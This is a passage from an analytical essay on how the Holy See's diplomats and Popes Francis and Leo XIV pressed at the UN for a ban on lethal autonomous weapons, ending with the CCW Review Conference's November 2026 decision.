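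Such restraint is reasonable because dignity is already in the UN Charter, so a government can accept it without accepting Genesis. But a delegate who agrees that soldiers have dignity may still wonder why it matters to a dying man whether a person or a program chose him as a target. The religious answer is that each human being is sacred to God, so no one may treat a person's death as a matter of sorting. The delegation offered no secular equivalent in these statements beyond the appeal to conscience.

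The statement of 3 April also left out arguments that had nothing to do with religion. It includes two quotations on the technocratic paradigm and its effects, but not the peace message's warnings about statistical approximations and hidden responsibility, which engineers and military lawyers take seriously. It also omits Francis's warning about terrorists, though governments worry about them a good deal.

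The delegation did bring Francis's doubts about war to the UN. In October 2024 it read the First Committee more than 200 words from his June 2023 address to the Security Council, including his statement that "wars are not just, but only peace is just". He had been more guarded on this point in *Fratelli Tutti*. The delegation did not connect these doubts with autonomous weapons, for instance by arguing that such weapons would make wars easier to start.

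### The G7 address in Geneva and New York

On 26 August 2024, at the Geneva expert group's first session after the summit, Balestrero opened by quoting the call for a ban in the G7 address. He quoted the address twice more, on the difference between a choice and a decision and on the need to protect human control over what AI programs choose.

The distinction between choice and decision was of practical use to the group. Its chair had circulated a draft with the phrases "appropriate control" and "human judgement", and Balestrero asked for a clearer common understanding of both. He then offered Francis's account, in which an ethical decision weighs the values at stake and the resulting duties as well as the outcome. A government could use this account as a test. An operator who approves a strike because the software gives it a high score has considered a predicted outcome, and perhaps nothing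 else. Balestrero gave the delegates a reason to ask what "judgement" should include, though he did not propose wording for the draft.

When Caccia argued that no set of algorithms can replicate human moral judgment, his footnote cited the Holy See's own 2021 Geneva paper rather than the Pope.

The Pope's G7 address is hard to find in the Holy See's statements in New York. The statements of February and April 2024 came before the address, so they could not have cited it. In April 2025, a statement to the Disarmament Commission cited a letter from Francis "on the Occasion of the G7 Summit" (Holy See, 2025), but this was his letter to the Bishop of Hiroshima about the 2023 summit in Japan, not the G7 address. The later statements compare as follows.

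| New York statement | Papal and other Church texts cited |
|---|---|
| First Committee general debate, October 2024 | Francis to the Security Council (2023); 2024 peace message |
| Humanitarian law, 28 January 2025 | Francis to the diplomatic corps (2024 and 2025) |
| Disarmament Commission, April 2025 | John XXIII, *Pacem in Terris*; Francis to the Bishop of Hiroshima (2023); 2024 peace message; Francis to the diplomatic corps (2025) |
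| Economic and Social Council, 6 May 2025 | Rome Call |
| Science and development forum, 7 May 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova*; Rome Call |
| Protection of civilians, 22 May 2025 | None in the passage on autonomous weapons |
| Conventional weapons, 24 October 2025 | None in the passage on autonomous weapons |

Lack of time explains only part of the difference. The expert group in Geneva exists to discuss autonomous weapons, while the First Committee speech of October 2024 also had to cover nuclear arms, cyberattacks, outer space and military spending. But "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" is only thirteen words long, and the delegation quoted 200 words of Francis on war in general that day. The mission may have treated the peace message as its standard text on AI and kept using it.

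The UN's informal consultations on autonomous weapons, held on 12 and 13 May 2025, were probably the best opportunity in New York to use the Pope's G7 address. According to Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, at least 96 states took part, and the meeting gave more attention to ethics and human rights than the Geneva talks had. The Holy See spoke on humanitarian considerations on the first day and on ethics on the second. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the speaker both times only as "Holy See (Mr.)".

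That could be Caccia, his deputy, Monsignor Robert Murphy, or another man on the staff. The mission's May newsletter doesn't list the consultations. It places Caccia at a different UN meeting, on child labour, on 13 May, though he could have attended both. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) posted statements from other participants in the two sessions, but none from the Holy See.

The Holy See's speaker in the ethics session may have quoted the passage Balestrero read out in Geneva, in which Francis described an ethical decision as being about values and also about duties. Peter Asaro spoke soon afterwards for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign against these weapons. In ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), he referred to "ethical decisions as discussed by the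 Representative of the Holy See", then argued that decisions about force are about both values and duties. But he could equally have drawn on moral philosophy, which has discussed values and duties for centuries.

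## How did the Holy See's call for a ban develop, and what became of it?

Vatican diplomats were asking governments to prohibit autonomous weapons at least eight years before Pope Francis did so at the G7 in 2024. In May 2014 the Holy See's observer in Geneva, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, complained to a UN meeting of experts about the "dehumanization of warfare", according to Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). Two years later the Holy See's Geneva mission set out "elements supporting the prohibition" of the weapons in a paper that the Caritas in Veritate Foundation (2021), a Catholic research body in Geneva, later reprinted. In November 2018 Archbishop Jurkovic asked the CCW's parties for a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit them, as they had done with other weapons, Catholic Online reported. Some of the wording in Francis's peace message also predated it.

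### Phrases the diplomats used first

In *Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity*, Gallagher (2023) told the General Assembly on 26 September that it was imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". Four weeks later, the Holy See's New York delegation said in its *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons in the First Committee* (2023) that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects". Francis used both phrases in his peace message that December. Neither speech credits these words to him, although both cite him in footnotes on other matters.

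The phrases are probably older still. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, in *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, quotes near-identical wording and adds that Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu reaffirmed the point about moral responsibility in Geneva in 2023. Balestrero took over Nwachukwu's Geneva post that June, so the Holy See had taken this position before Gallagher spoke.

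The most likely common source is *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper the Holy See submitted to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, reported that the Holy See was disappointed with the expert group's slow progress towards negotiations. Its diplomats continued to treat the paper as an authority. Balestrero's August 2024 speech, published with its notes in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024), cites it between two references to the Pope's G7 address. The phrases could still have come from another of the mission's speeches, because the Geneva observers reuse each other's language. Nwachukwu said that battlefields were becoming "playgrounds" for trying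 out "more and more sophisticated weapons", and Aleteia's *Holy See calls on UN to end AI weapons development* (2024) quotes Balestrero calling them "testing grounds" for such weapons.

Vatican departments usually help draft such papal messages. The Secretariat of State, where Gallagher works, handles both papal texts and diplomacy, so an official may have put existing diplomatic language into the Pope's message. Francis made it his teaching by signing it, whoever wrote it first. In its statement of 3 April 2024, the delegation credited the words on human oversight to Francis, though Gallagher had used them first. It may have left the words on moral responsibility unmarked because it regarded them as its own.

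Gallagher's speech also drew on a remark by Pope Francis about discrimination against the weak and excluded. Francis had objected to entrusting "the decision about someone's life and future" to an algorithm, and Gallagher said the same principle held for autonomous weapons. Francis himself made a similar argument about weapons at the G7 nine months later.

### A deadline from Guterres

The New York delegation took its main demand from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. His July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026 to prohibit LAWS "that function without human control or oversight". The delegation welcomed this recommendation on 11 October in the Holy See's *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023), and supported it again on 24 October. In both speeches it quoted Francis on peace and the arms trade, but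 it had no papal call for a ban on autonomous weapons to quote.

The delegation ended its quotation of Guterres early. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* explains that he wanted to ban weapons that lack human control and also do not comply with international humanitarian law. If a weapon must meet both conditions, the ban would not cover an unsupervised machine that obeyed the law, the kind Arkin hopes for, whereas the version the delegation quoted would. The shorter version fits the Holy See's moral objection better, since that objection doesn't depend on how lawfully a machine behaves, though the delegation may only have been saving time.

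The delegation's language was stronger than Guterres's and, at that point, than the Pope's. On 11 October the delegation called giving machines the capacity to kill on their own "not only legally questionable, but also morally abhorrent". On 24 October it added that the weapons "violate the dictates of public conscience", an allusion to the Martens clause, which has been part of the laws of war since 1899. The clause protects people in situations that no treaty covers by appealing to the principles of humanity and to public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon illegal by itself, and there is no agreed way to measure public conscience. In a 2024 statement, the Holy See cited a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April as a sign of growing public awareness, but people who attend such conferences are not a cross-section of the public.

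The delegation wanted states to refrain from developing the weapons until they had a treaty. Gallagher had asked for a moratorium lasting until negotiations ended. Neither proposal addressed the fact that much of the necessary software has other uses. A program that recognises trucks can help a pilot choose a target or help a drone choose one without a pilot, so a government could observe a pause and still do most of the development work.

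In October 2024 the Holy See repeated the passage to the First Committee almost word for word, again citing Guterres. The delegation did not mention that Francis had called for a ban four months earlier.

### The nuclear comparison

Francis's peace message had asked for a wider treaty to regulate AI "in its many forms", and Caccia repeated the call at the Disarmament Commission in April 2024. He combined it with a proposal for an international agency on AI, which the diplomats had made before the Pope's message. The Holy See's footnote for the agency cites paragraph 24 of the 2021 paper. The next footnote, for the Pope's treaty, reads "Idem" (the same source). This is almost certainly a mistake, because Caccia cited section 8 of the peace message when he returned to the subject a year later.

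Caccia based his case on nuclear history. In 1957, governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature eleven years later, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections. Caccia thought the agency and the treaty had strengthened each other and that AI could be governed in a similar way. If so, states need not wait for a treaty before creating an agency. Gallagher seems to have had the same model in mind in 2023, when he wanted an AI organisation to promote "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". That wording closely follows Article IV of the NPT.

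The comparison is less helpful on enforcement. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but a software update may be enough to turn a drone whose pilot approves each strike into one that attacks by itself. Caccia did not explain how an agency would detect such an update, and Gallagher gave his proposed organisation no inspectors. The NPT is also an awkward precedent for a ban because it recognised five states as nuclear powers, and the Holy See considers even possessing nuclear weapons immoral.

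On 7 April 2025, two weeks before Francis died, Caccia addressed the Commission and encouraged states to establish "a legal framework" for new technologies. This sounded milder than the binding treaty Francis had urged, and Caccia did not mention autonomous weapons. He did warn that turning AI into a weapon "could pose further existential risks", presumably in addition to the nuclear risks he had just discussed. The Vatican had raised such fears in *Antiqua et Nova* that January, but Caccia neither cited the note nor described the danger. He went on to hope that the Commission's recommendations would help states adopt "binding instruments", so he probably still wanted a treaty.

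### Which weapons would the ban cover?

At the G7 Francis asked states to ban the use of all LAWS, while the delegation wanted to prohibit those that work without human control or oversight. The two demands are the same if LAWS lack human control by definition, but states had no agreed definition, as Catholic News Agency pointed out that summer. Some might apply the term to a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The delegation's wording could permit that weapon, because the operator provides oversight.

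Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life suggests a wider ban, since an operator who fails to press the stop button in time has not chosen the target. But Francis wanted the ban to begin with "ever greater and proper human control", so he may have thought that a weapon under enough control would be acceptable, or would no longer count as autonomous.

His diplomats took the narrower view in Geneva. Two months after the summit, according to Aleteia, Balestrero accepted research into autonomous weapons as a way to identify which ones conflict with humanitarian law, so that states could set prohibitions and restrictions. Restrictions would be pointless if the treaty banned every such weapon.

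### After Francis

The delegation kept calling for a ban after the change of pope. On 22 May 2025, two weeks after Leo XIV's election, the Holy See (2025) told a UN debate on the protection of civilians that it strongly supported a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026, though it did not cite any pope.

At the Security Council that September, Gallagher called for an "immediate moratorium on the development or use of LAWS" (Holy See, 2025), a stricter pause than he had requested in 2023. He was less explicit about the treaty than the New York delegation. He asked for an instrument to keep life-and-death decisions under meaningful human control, but left out the word "prohibit". He also warned that AI in nuclear command and control would add unknown risks to deterrence. He based his moral argument against LAWS on *Antiqua et Nova*, which Francis had approved, and cited Leo only on the general effects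 of AI.

In April 2024, Caccia's delegation objected to LAWS "that lack the appropriate human control", which implied that other LAWS might have it. On 17 October 2025, he told the First Committee that LAWS, "which operate without meaningful human control", cross every legal, security, humanitarian and ethical boundary. He was now describing the lack of control as a feature of all LAWS, which brought him closer to Francis's wording at the G7, but he still based the demand for a treaty on Guterres's call.

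A week later the Holy See (2025) compared autonomous weapons with landmines, which anyone can set off by accident, and said that decisions over life and death "must not be surrendered to machines". The comparison is apt, since landmines meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The delegation quoted Leo XIV in both October speeches, but the quotations were about government spending on arms.

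On 30 October 2026, the year of his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo said that AI must be "disarmed". He encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", according to Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. Leo also recalled Francis's G7 address and extended the argument about responsibility. Francis had denied that a machine could be responsible for a killing, but Leo worried that the law might hold it responsible anyway, which would benefit whoever built or launched it. He feared that giving AI systems legal personhood, as some people propose, would leave victims to confront a "faceless entity".

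The Holy See's paper for the November conference defined the proposed ban more precisely. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the proposal as a moratorium on developing and using LAWS, with a "clear and specific prohibition" on those that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental human casualties. Silverman reports that Guterres and the ICRC's president had similarly called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line in August.

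This test depends on what a weapon attacks, whereas the New York delegation had asked whether a person controlled it. The prohibition would not cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles unless the gun was likely to hit a manned aircraft, so the Holy See had partly answered a question Francis left open. A munition that seeks out tanks is harder to classify because it targets a vehicle but will also kill the crew, whose deaths could hardly be called accidental.

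In the paper, the Holy See also warned that opposing sides' algorithms might interact in unforeseen ways and cause "rapid and uncontrollable escalation". For instance, if two armies programmed their border defences to return fire instantly, a false alarm could start a battle before either government heard about it. Military commanders can take this danger seriously even if they don't accept the Church's teaching on moral agents.

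### What Geneva decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, describes a plan by a coalition of 50 states for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 governments favoured binding rules by midweek, but the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus.

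In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without settling whether it would be legally binding. Løvold (2026) describes the negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he clearly favours one. By his account, a widely supported proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 gave way on Friday to a "framework protocol" and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and neither was in the draft by half past three.

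The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed part of this account, telling AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Thöni expects the new talks to separate weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states can regulate. That would restore much of the distinction that Russia had removed from the text.

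The decision moved the talks forward a little. The expert group's task had been only to formulate elements of an instrument. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a United Nations transcript shows, and governments have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

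The United States, Russia and Israel oppose such rules, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports. The United States and Russia argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Washington would largely let each state impose its own controls in line with that law, according to Bot Mutiny. Guterres and the ICRC's president answered in August that new weapons were putting "increasing strain on legal frameworks". The law forbids attacks on civilians, for example, but does not specify how long a machine may search for targets unsupervised, or over how large an area.

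The Holy See can give a more radical answer, that a weapon could be morally abhorrent even if its every strike were lawful. But its New York delegation often argued instead that only people with a conscience can ensure that weapons are used lawfully. That claim can be tested, and a government that expects its machines' strikes to be lawful has little reason to accept a ban.

The Star reported in 2023 that some governments also fear a treaty would constrain them while enemies or armed groups built the weapons anyway, and ask how to distinguish computer-aided weapons from autonomous ones. The Vatican's warning of an arms race does little to reassure a state whose neighbour refuses to sign. Le Poidevin reported in March 2026 that European governments had recently left the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats. The Holy See's warning about escalation is a better reply to such governments,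 because a state has reason to fear how its own machines will react whether or not its enemy signs.

The Holy See got neither a ban nor a moratorium in Geneva. Its New York delegation had repeated Guterres's 2026 deadline since 2023, and he leaves office at the end of the year. As a party to the CCW, the Holy See could have blocked the decision, as could any of the states that wanted a treaty. But The Straits Times reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had argued that those states could not leave "with empty hands".

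Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, had told Le Poidevin in March that some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere if the conference failed to agree. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, when they concluded the Ottawa Convention outside the CCW. If they held a similar conference on autonomous weapons and opened it to all states, the Holy See would have a vote. The United States and Russia could not veto a treaty there, but they could refuse to sign it.
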